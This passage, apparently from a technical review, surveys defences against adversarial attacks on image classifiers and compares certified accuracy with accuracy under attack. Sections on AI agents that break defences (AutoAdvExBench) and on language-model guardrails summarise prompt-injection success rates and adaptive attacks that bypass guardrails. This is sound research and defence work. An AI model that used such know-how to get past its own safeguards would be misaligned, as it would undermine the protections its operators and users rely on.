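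According to the fitted formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score around 90 per cent on the attacked images, because about a tenth of them no longer match their labels. In one example, the attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". The human study was small, so the 90 per cent figure is approximate, but it suggests that 100 per cent is the wrong target for this test.

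Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the H100 graphics processors common in 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the 73.71 per cent network.

Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, after training 320 networks. In their fit, accuracy under AutoAttack is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation would therefore raise accuracy from 60 per cent to about 61.4 per cent, while carbon emissions would rise almost ninefold. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of weights were the best predictors of a network's robustness. Better data and methods are therefore more promising than computation alone.

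### Defensive distillation and other hidden gradients

Defensive distillation, introduced in 2015, trains one network, then trains a second on the first network's class probabilities. During training, both networks divide their scores by a number T, called the temperature, before computing probabilities. In use, the second network skips this division, so the scores it converts to probabilities are about T times as large as in training. The cross-entropy gradient then nearly vanishes, as it does for any network with very large scores.

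Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature, then skips the division at test time. Skipping it does not change which class has the highest score, so it removes no adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks about as easily as ordinary ones.

Some designs hide gradients in other ways, such as very deep chains of operations. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences without certificates that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine had claimed robustness against attackers who know the weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. (Carlini and colleagues later gave the number of defences broken in this study as eight.)

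Masked gradients don't stop a verifier, because it computes its bounds from the weights. It can even carry interval bounds through a rounding step, since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If a unit's value lies between 0.31 and 0.58 and the step rounds to the nearest tenth, the output lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A certificate is therefore possible in principle at any point that has no adversarial example.

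### Detectors of adversarial inputs

A detector tries to recognise altered pictures so that the system can reject them. Let d(x′) be the detector's score and τ the threshold above which the system rejects an input. The system is safe at x if every permitted input is either classified correctly or rejected, which holds if

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \max\big(m(x'),\; d(x') - \tau\big) > 0$$

Designers usually train and test the detector d on the output of known attacks. Catching 99 per cent of those pictures does not bound the minimum, because an attacker can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

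A proof is possible if the detector is also a ReLU network. The maximum of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so the whole expression is one larger ReLU network that the verifiers described earlier can bound. Wong and Kolter's rule, which rejects any input whose predicted label has no certificate, is a detector that already has a guarantee.

### Input transformations and diffusion purification

Some defences clean the picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or blurring it. Diffusion purification adds noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's change. These methods can work well against an attacker who does not know about them, but that doesn't put a bound on the adversarial loss, because an informed attacker looks for changes that survive the cleaning.

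*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls when the attacker knows the defence, using 60 online-shop pages read by a web-browsing AI agent. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0 per cent when the attacker did not know the defence to 8.3 per cent when the attacker did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent. The sample is small, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two JPEG results (28.3 to 51.7 and 1.7 to 16.7) do not overlap. According to the paper, informed attacks have also reduced the robustness reported for diffusion purification on image classifiers.

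Croce and others examined nine defences in 2022 that adjust the input or the network for each prediction, and they found these ineffective too.

Purification and denoised smoothing can use the same diffusion model and classifier, but purification normally classifies the cleaned image without measuring how often the prediction would stay the same under fresh noise. A user of purification can therefore get a certificate by switching to denoised smoothing, which requires many more predictions.

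### Ensembles and randomised defences

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, in the hope that a change which fools one will not fool the others. Without a proof, one change may still fool enough of them to make the ensemble wrong. An attacker can search for such a change by treating the average as a single network and attacking that.

It is easy to add a certificate if verifiers can bound the members. With K networks, the average margin over a wrong class i satisfies

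$$m_i(x') = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_i^{(k)}(x') \;\geq\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \underline{m}_i^{(k)}$$

where the underlined terms are the proven lower bounds for the separate networks. If three networks have bounds of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, the ensemble's margin over that class is at least 0.3, even though the third network has no certificate alone. If the networks vote on a label instead, three certified members out of five guarantee the result. An ensemble of networks with vacuous bounds gains nothing from either rule.

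Randomised defences change the picture or the network unpredictably, for example by resizing the picture or switching off some units. An attacker can average over the randomness, as Croce and Hein did when they halved one such defence's accuracy. If the system accepts repeated attempts, the attacker can also try again. An input that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Randomised smoothing avoids this weakness because its theorem covers the most likely answer, which random variation between attempts cannot change. The theorem needs a known noise distribution, so a defence with another kind of randomness must add suitable noise and a vote to use it.

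### Letting language models attack the defences

A defence may be weak even if its designers tested it with adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had been tested this way, and circumvented all of them with attacks designed for each one. Designing such attacks requires experts, so few defences are tested this thoroughly.

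Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents based on language models could break such defences in place of human researchers. They automatically filtered 612,495 papers down to 1,652 that might describe a defence, then selected 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a Google self-study course that were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

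An agent is given the paper, the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within a fixed ℓ∞ radius, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to below half its accuracy on the original images, which is a demanding threshold. The adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's comparison fell from 87.14 to 44.04 per cent, so it would narrowly avoid being counted as broken. So would a defence with the same scores and a claimed robust accuracy of 80 per cent, even though that claim would be false.

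The agents worked through the task in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations passed each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the March 2025 version.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Most of the agents' failures came before they reached the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. A defence that withstood the agents may therefore have survived only because it was hard to run. The successes also need careful interpretation, because Carlini and colleagues simplified some defences and note that these versions may be weaker than the originals.

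The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gives newer results.

| Attacker | Rewritten defences broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models perform almost equally well on the rewritten defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the originals. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably do better than these figures suggest. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than thirty existing methods. As agents improve, a defence without a proof may face a serious adaptive attack soon after publication.

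### Guardrails for language models

Companies that deploy language models train them to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check prompts or answers. None of these defences is guaranteed to withstand arbitrary prompts. Designers measure how often they fail on a set of test prompts, but an attacker can write others. The set of changes a proof would have to cover is also much harder to define than a ball around an image, because one request can be worded in countless ways.

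Measured failure rates vary widely. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and in 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, they succeeded against Sol in only 3.1 per cent of cases, so the rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

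Adaptive attacks are a problem for prompt-injection defences, as they are for image defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study whose attacks bypassed all eight defences it tested. Some guardrails are unreliable even without an attacker. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that the five guardrails it examined sometimes changed their verdict when the input included a single harmless, irrelevant document.

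In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Suppose a checker could verify this for some harmful prompt when n is very large. A short program could then search all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. But that program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

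The argument shows that any given checker will fail to establish some facts about the length of programs. It does not show that a harmful prompt gets through, because a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that rejects everything blocks every harmful prompt, although it is useless. Vassilev's practical advice, which does not depend on the proof, is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

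*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a more precise limit for filters on a model's output. If the model can produce every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For some policies, such as blocking every program that would perform a harmful action, no such algorithm exists. Any filter that blocks all forbidden outputs must then also block infinitely many permitted ones. For outputs of limited length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list, but knowing that the list exists does not provide a way to write it. The theorem also sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so an imperfect filter can still be very accurate in ordinary use.

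Existing certificates for text cover only narrow kinds of change. In 2019, Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to certify text classifiers against an attacker who may replace words with listed synonyms. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues certified a filter for harmful prompts against added text. Their method, erase-and-check, removes up to d tokens (words or parts of words) from the end of a prompt, one at a time. It runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt that the filter recognises, one of the versions checked is the original, so the method blocks it. The guarantee does not cover a reworded request or a harmful prompt that the filter misses even without added text.

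### Where each defence stands

| Defence | What it minimises or checks | Proof | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | loss on attacked training images, a lower bound on their adversarial loss | none | measured robustness has largely held |
| TRADES | ordinary loss plus the change in class probabilities under attack | none | has held up like adversarial training; part of the method behind the 73.71% network |
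| Defensive distillation | loss against another network's class probabilities | none | broken in 2017 |
| Other gradient-hiding designs | varies; gradients become useless to the attacker | none | six of seven broken completely in 2018, one partly |
| Detectors | whether the input looks altered | none, unless a verifier bounds detector and classifier together | ten bypassed in 2017 |
| Input transformations | nothing; they clean the picture before classification | none | weak against attackers who know them |
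| Diffusion purification | nothing; a diffusion model cleans the picture | none, though denoised smoothing has one | informed attacks have lowered the reported robustness |
| Ensembles | average score or vote of several networks | none, unless enough members have useful bounds | only as credible as the attack on the whole ensemble |
| Randomised defences without a smoothing proof | answer after a random change | none | averaging over the randomness halved one defence's accuracy |
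| Filters and refusal training | whether a prompt or answer seems harmful | none against arbitrary prompts; narrow certificates for synonyms and added text | failure rates vary widely and rise with repeated attempts |

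## Why certified accuracy falls below accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 73.71 per cent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. The best certified accuracy among the ReLU networks compared earlier is 35.84 per cent. The two networks are very different, so the need for a proof may not explain the whole difference of almost 38 points. In AD-CERT, a certifiable student network is trained to imitate an attack-trained teacher. Melis and colleagues measured both the student and the teacher, and their results help to divide the difference into parts.

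| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson's large network, trained on attacks | 93.68% | 73.71% | none reported |
| AD-CERT's teacher, trained on attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT's student, trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The difference between the two attack-trained networks accounts for 31.72 of the 37.87 points, and the difference between teacher and student under the same attack accounts for another 5.30. Only the remaining 0.85 points separate the student's accuracy under attack from its certified accuracy.

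### A network trained for certification

The student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent. Only 85 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the student's certified accuracy. The results are similar in the other settings that Melis and colleagues tested.

| Setting | Student under AutoAttack | Student certified | Undecided |
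|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

The undecided share is largest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, where training gives the interval bounds far less weight than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### A network trained only by attack

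For the teacher, the bounds leave almost everything open. Its robust accuracy could be anything up to 41.99 per cent.

The "about 0 per cent" in the table is based on the first ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. If those ten were a random sample, the certifiable share could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Testing every image that survived AutoAttack could take 49 days on one machine, which explains the small sample.

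We can infer little about the teacher's robustness from a certified accuracy near zero. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify exactly, but its certified radii are tiny if its margins are small.

The teacher's robustness is probably real, since AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.85 per cent of the images on the student. But that figure may not hold for the teacher, which was trained to resist gradient attacks and has no certificates that would reveal a failed attack.

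### Comparing the best networks of each kind

Proofs do not account for the 31.72-point gap between the two attack-trained networks, which differ in size and amount of training. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 94-layer network and 500 million training samples. The teacher has seven layers and was trained for 30 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 1.5 million samples.

The student's training also used little computation, about four and a half hours on part of one A100 graphics processor. Even at peak speed, the processor could perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations in that time, compared with more than 10²¹ for the large network.

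Certified training on the same scale might not gain 32 points, because interval bounds widen with depth and a verifier would have to handle a far larger network. SortNet, the sorting network with limited sensitivity, certifies 40.39 per cent, which reduces the headline difference to 33.3 points, but it also used far less data and computation than the large network.

Part of the shortfall from 100 per cent accuracy comes from altered images that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images that fooled their network as invalid, because too few of the viewers (three team members and GPT-4) recognised the original class. For about 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Certifying the original label on such an image would mean proving that the network classifies the altered version differently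 from most of those viewers. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.49 per cent.

### When attacks and certificates rank networks differently

Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teachers and verifier. CC-DIST imitates the teacher's features instead of its class probabilities. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

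| Setting | AD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.38 / 65.20 | 69.97 / 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.46 / 35.60 | 35.69 / 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.68 / 27.68 | 32.66 / 23.57 |

(The AD-CERT network at 2/255 appears to be the one listed earlier with 65.08 per cent. Repeated runs of a verifier with a time limit can settle slightly different numbers of images.)

At 2/255, CC-DIST scores 1.59 points higher than AD-CERT under attack but 5.40 points lower in certification. Its true robust accuracy lies between 59.80 and 69.97 per cent, and AD-CERT's lies between 65.20 and 68.38 per cent. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. AD-CERT is the better choice for a user who needs certificates, but the results do not show that CC-DIST is easier to attack. De Palma's own version of CC-DIST certified 64.60 per cent, so the choice of teacher and settings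 may explain much of the certification deficit here.

We can be certain which of two networks is more robust on a test set only when one network's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. This happened at 8/255 with a different teacher, where AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 35.84 per cent and CC-DIST had an accuracy of 35.76 per cent under AutoAttack. This proves that the AD-CERT network is robust on at least eight more of the test images than the CC-DIST network, but another training run could reverse such a small lead.

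### Separating the causes

An image can remain undecided because the attack missed an adversarial example, the relaxation was too loose or the search ran out of time. Accuracy given up in training instead lowers both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the loss is visible only when the network is compared with another.

Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether a weak attack or a loose relaxation accounts for the gap at a given point. If the verifier finds an adversarial example, the attack missed it. If it certifies the point, the relaxation was too loose to do so. If it reaches its time limit first, the cause remains unknown.

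In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of assessing robustness on small MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. For each network they ran a PGD attack, an exact mixed-integer search with a one-hour limit, the triangle relaxation solved as tightly as possible, and Wong and Kolter's faster solution of the same relaxation.

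For a network trained against attacks at radius 0.1, the error was 15.86 per cent, counting both ordinary mistakes and successful PGD attacks. The exact search raised this to 16.25 per cent and proved that the true error was at most 34.37 per cent. The triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 61.59 per cent, and the faster method gave 71.34 per cent. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the first row below, in percentage points. The other rows show the same calculation for a conventionally trained network and for one trained on Wong and Kolter's bound.

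| Training, radius | Attack missed | Search ran out of time | Triangle relaxation too loose | Faster solver looser still | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks, 0.1 | 0.39 | 18.12 | 27.22 | 9.75 | 55.48 |
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 0.00 | 40.67 | 3.91 | 1.44 | 46.02 |
| For certification, 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 2.79 | 1.08 | 4.93 |

On the attack-trained network, the relaxation and its faster solver account for at least two thirds of the total gap. On the conventionally trained network, most points are undecided, and some of them may have adversarial examples that PGD also missed. The network trained for certification has no time-outs, so its true error is exactly 14.45 per cent.

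Measuring what is lost in training requires two networks that differ as little as possible. Melis and colleagues trained one student with AD-CERT's distillation term alone and another with the interval term added. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both students had the same teacher.

| Student's training loss | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 77.08% | 41.64% | not reported |
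| Distillation and interval bounds | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |

The interval term comes with a loss of 23.6 points on unaltered images but only 5.2 under attack. At 2/255, the losses were 9.4 points on unaltered images and 5.2 under attack. A loss is not inevitable, since on MNIST at radius 0.3 AD-CERT's student scored 94.64 per cent under AutoAttack, slightly above its teacher's 93.83.

These comparisons suggest different remedies. More computing time helps with time-outs, a tighter relaxation helps with loose bounds, and a stronger attack helps if the points are vulnerable. If accuracy has been lost, the remedy is a different training method or architecture.

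### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues prove that better solvers can improve one large family of verifiers, those based on layer-wise convex relaxations, only up to a fixed limit. Such a relaxation replaces each non-linear step with convex bounds on its output, using an interval for each unit's input. The family includes interval propagation, Wong and Kolter's dual bound, CROWN and DeepZ. For a ReLU, the tightest bounds of this kind form the triangle described earlier.

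It might seem that the dual of the original problem, with the ReLUs left exact, would give a better bound than the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that it gives the same one. With the same interval limits on the units, and under mild conditions on the non-linear steps,

$$\text{any layer-wise bound} \;\leq\; \text{best triangle bound} \;=\; \text{best dual bound} \;\leq\; \text{worst-case margin}$$

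The result covers ReLUs, sigmoids and max pooling over separate groups of units, among others. The middle value is the convex relaxation barrier. The theorem does not establish how far this barrier lies below the worst-case margin, so Salman and colleagues measured the gap in experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time.

For ten MNIST images, on networks trained conventionally or against attacks, the smallest successful change PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the triangle relaxation could certify. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. Some of this gap may exist because PGD does not always find the smallest successful change.

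The barrier depends on the network, so training can move it closer to the true margin. On a network trained for certification and tested at radius 0.3, the true error was 59.85 per cent, and the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 60.17 per cent.

Methods outside the family can also exceed the barrier on the same network. For the earlier two-ReLU network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and inputs between −1 and 1, the barrier is −0.5. The semidefinite program gives a bound of 0.086, and branch and bound finds the exact minimum of 0.5.

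Verifiers can also get past the barrier by keeping a unit's separate inputs in the relaxation instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation of this kind for single neurons. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. The two outputs therefore sum to at most 2, which gives the exact worst-case margin of 0.5. The triangle cannot express these limits because it contains x₁ + x₂ but not x₂ alone. In the paper's experiments, a fast method using the tighter relaxation outperformed the strongest possible method inside the barrier.

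### What no choice of weights can fix

Salman and colleagues take the network as given. A separate question is whether another network could compute the same function, or classify the same points, and have tight bounds.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, answer this for intervals with three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are negative, and 0 is positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. One that achieves this is

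$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|$$

The lowest output for inputs within ε of 0 is 1 − ε. Interval arithmetic allows for both ReLUs outputting ε at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, so it certifies the point only for radii below ½.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can have interval certificates for all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output zero at both −1 and 1, where the label changes. They also show that when two inputs share an output, some interval strictly between them has a computed range that contains this output. Here the shared output is zero, so certification fails at some radius below 1.

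This theorem does not settle what happens at smaller radii. Mirman and colleagues cite a 2020 result that networks with useful interval bounds can approximate continuous functions, much as ordinary networks can. The theorem also depends on the activation. If a unit computes |x| directly, interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 − ε in the example. In the paper's preliminary tests, however, such activations made neither training nor certification easier.

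A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points 2 apart have alternating labels and the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each of them. For any α up to 1, intervals cannot certify all the points at radius α if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more. At α = 0.5, nine points are too many, although a network with one hidden layer can classify any number of them robustly.

These theorems do not establish why certified accuracies are low in practice, although Mirman and colleagues present them as an explanation. The three-point result concerns radii close to half the distance between opposite classes. Two photographs of different things usually differ by far more than 16/255 in at least one pixel, so a radius of 8/255 need not be close to half the distance between them. Neither theorem gives a maximum certified accuracy for CIFAR-10.

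In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) extend the question to tighter single-neuron relaxations, asking which functions a ReLU network can express so that the computed bounds are exact. For functions of one input, tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more functions, and can do so for exponentially more networks that compute the same function. With several inputs, even the tightest single-neuron relaxation cannot give exact bounds for the whole class of convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions, whatever network computes them.

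The maximum of two inputs is a function of this class, and a network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the highest output is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 at (1, 1). A certificate needs only a positive margin, so an inexact bound may still be enough. The result therefore does not show that any particular image is impossible to certify.

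Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several units jointly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these are also incomplete for general ReLU networks. They become complete if the user adds a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs to the network or divides the input region into suitable convex pieces. Adding ReLUs cannot make single-neuron relaxations complete, and they need the region divided into more pieces. Since exact verification is NP-hard, neither method can be efficient for every network unless P = NP.

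### Smoothing and the number of pixels

Randomised smoothing does not use these relaxations, but it has its own difficulty with ℓ∞ attackers. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image with d values has corners at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. Gaussian smoothing must therefore certify an ℓ2 radius of at least ε√d to cover the whole ball:

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \;\geq\; \epsilon \sqrt{d}$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the right-hand side is 1.74, so if 99 per cent of the votes go to the correct class, σ must be at least 0.75. A classifier can recognise few photographs at that noise level. No formula based on p alone can lower the required σ, because the worst base classifier can have its boundary at right angles to the line from the image to a corner.

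Changing the noise distribution does not remove the factor √d. Suppose some noise guarantees radius ε for every base classifier that gives the correct class a probability of at least p. If the noise varied little in the direction of a corner, a shift to that corner would separate the shifted noise almost completely from the original. Some classifier could then return the correct class on nearly all the original noise and almost never on the shifted noise. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can fall far from its mean, turns this into a minimum variance in each corner direction. Averaged over all corners, it gives

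$$\text{average noise variance per pixel value} \;>\; \frac{(1 - p)\,\epsilon^2 d}{4}$$

For fixed p and ε, the standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to √d. The argument covers only certificates that hold for every base classifier with the same p. A method that uses more information about the classifier could do better. The argument also does not apply to SortNet, which bounds sensitivity in ℓ∞ distance directly.

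### Comparing different threat models

Certificates and attacks in different norms need converting to the same threat model before anyone compares them. For any change δ to an image with d values,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \;\leq\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \;\leq\; \sqrt{d}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$$

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is much smaller for large images. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε.

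| Conversion | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance reached by ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| ℓ2 distance reached by ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by ℓ2 radius 2 | 9.2/255 | 1.3/255 |

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce HyCAS, a defence that combines layers of limited sensitivity with random noise inside the network. They say that it narrows the gap between certified and empirical robustness, but the certificates are for ℓ2 changes and the attacks they emphasise use ℓ∞ changes. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack could therefore both rise without tighter bounds on robustness to either kind of change.

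HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 70.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, which covers much smaller perturbations than the AutoAttack evaluation in which Bartoldson and colleagues measured 73.71 per cent. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1.15/255, compared with 8/255 in the attack. Covering 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best reported figures for HyCAS are 23.4 per cent at radius 1.5 and 12.5 per cent at radius 2, so its certified accuracy at 1.74 should lie between these, well below the 35.84 per cent of AD-CERT's student.

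The HyCAS certificates also need a better proof. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of the network is at most 2-Lipschitz and that a stack of these blocks is also at most 2-Lipschitz. But the bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so for ten blocks their argument supports a constant of 1,024 rather than 2, which would make the certified radii 512 times smaller.

The standard smoothing theorem does not justify all the reported radii either. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, it certifies a radius of at most 0.95, yet the paper reports a certified accuracy of 22.9 per cent at radius 1.5 for that noise level. Without another proof, radii above the theorem's limit are not certified even against ℓ2 attacks.

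## Checking what a certificate covers

A certificate is a theorem about one network, one input and one threat model, and its proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. If a system in use departs from any of these conditions, the theorem may be true but not apply to that system. The software that produces the proof may also contain errors.

### The permitted changes

Suppose a grey-scale picture shows a white bar, 20 pixels tall, on a black background, and the attacker shifts the bar sideways by one pixel. Twenty pixels turn white and twenty turn black. A person would hardly notice, but the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of √40 ≈ 6.3, so a certificate at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 2 does not cover it. Small rotations also move sharp edges. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and warn that ℓp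 certificates are unlikely to cover such changes. A user who expects shifts or rotations needs a certificate for that threat model, like the proofs about camera movement in the verification contest.

A patch is a small area, such as a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker can set every pixel freely. A 5 × 5 patch covers only 2.4 per cent of a 32 × 32 colour picture, but it can change 75 values by up to 1 each, so the ℓ2 size of the change can reach 8.7.

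Certificates against patches therefore use a different kind of proof. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply a method called PatchCleanser, which blacks out parts of the picture with square masks. They use 36 overlapping masks, placed so that any permitted patch lies wholly inside at least one of them. The system answers in three steps:

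1. Classify the picture under each single mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the prediction never changes, return it.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

A clean picture receives a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in total. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture. Some mask hides the patch completely. With that mask applied, the altered and clean pictures are identical, so the prediction is correct whatever the second mask is. If all the single-mask predictions agree, they therefore agree on the correct label. If they disagree, every wrong prediction fails the second step, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the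 correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the prediction made with the mask that hides the patch passes the second step. The system therefore returns the correct label in every case.

A patch certificate holds for any content inside the patch, but not for a faint change to the whole picture, because masking part of the picture cannot remove such a change. It therefore protects against different attackers than an ℓ∞ certificate does, and neither certificate implies the other.

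### Whether the input was already attacked

Researchers usually certify clean test pictures with known labels, but a deployed system receives pictures of unknown origin. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that the certified picture may itself be an adversarial example. They conclude that the existence of a certificate does not indicate whether someone has attacked the input.

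This conclusion is too strong when the attacker's changes have a known limit. By the detection rule described earlier, a picture that is altered by at most ε and gets a different label from the original cannot have a certificate at ε. A more general limit follows from the same idea. If a clean picture x and an altered picture x′ have different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap, because an input in both balls would have two labels. Writing r for the certified radius,

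$$r(x) + r(x') \;\leq\; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Suppose a clean picture has a certified radius of 0.3 and the attacker moves it by 0.5 to get a wrong label. The altered picture can have a certified radius of at most 0.2. A system that requires a certified radius of at least 0.5 will reject it, but a system that accepts any positive radius may accept it. If the attacker can move the picture by 1.2, the altered picture can have a radius of up to 0.9, and both systems may accept it.

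Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The inequality provides some backing, since it bounds the radius whenever the attack's size is bounded. If the attack's size is unbounded, their conclusion stands. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, cites work by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein on this problem of adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates.

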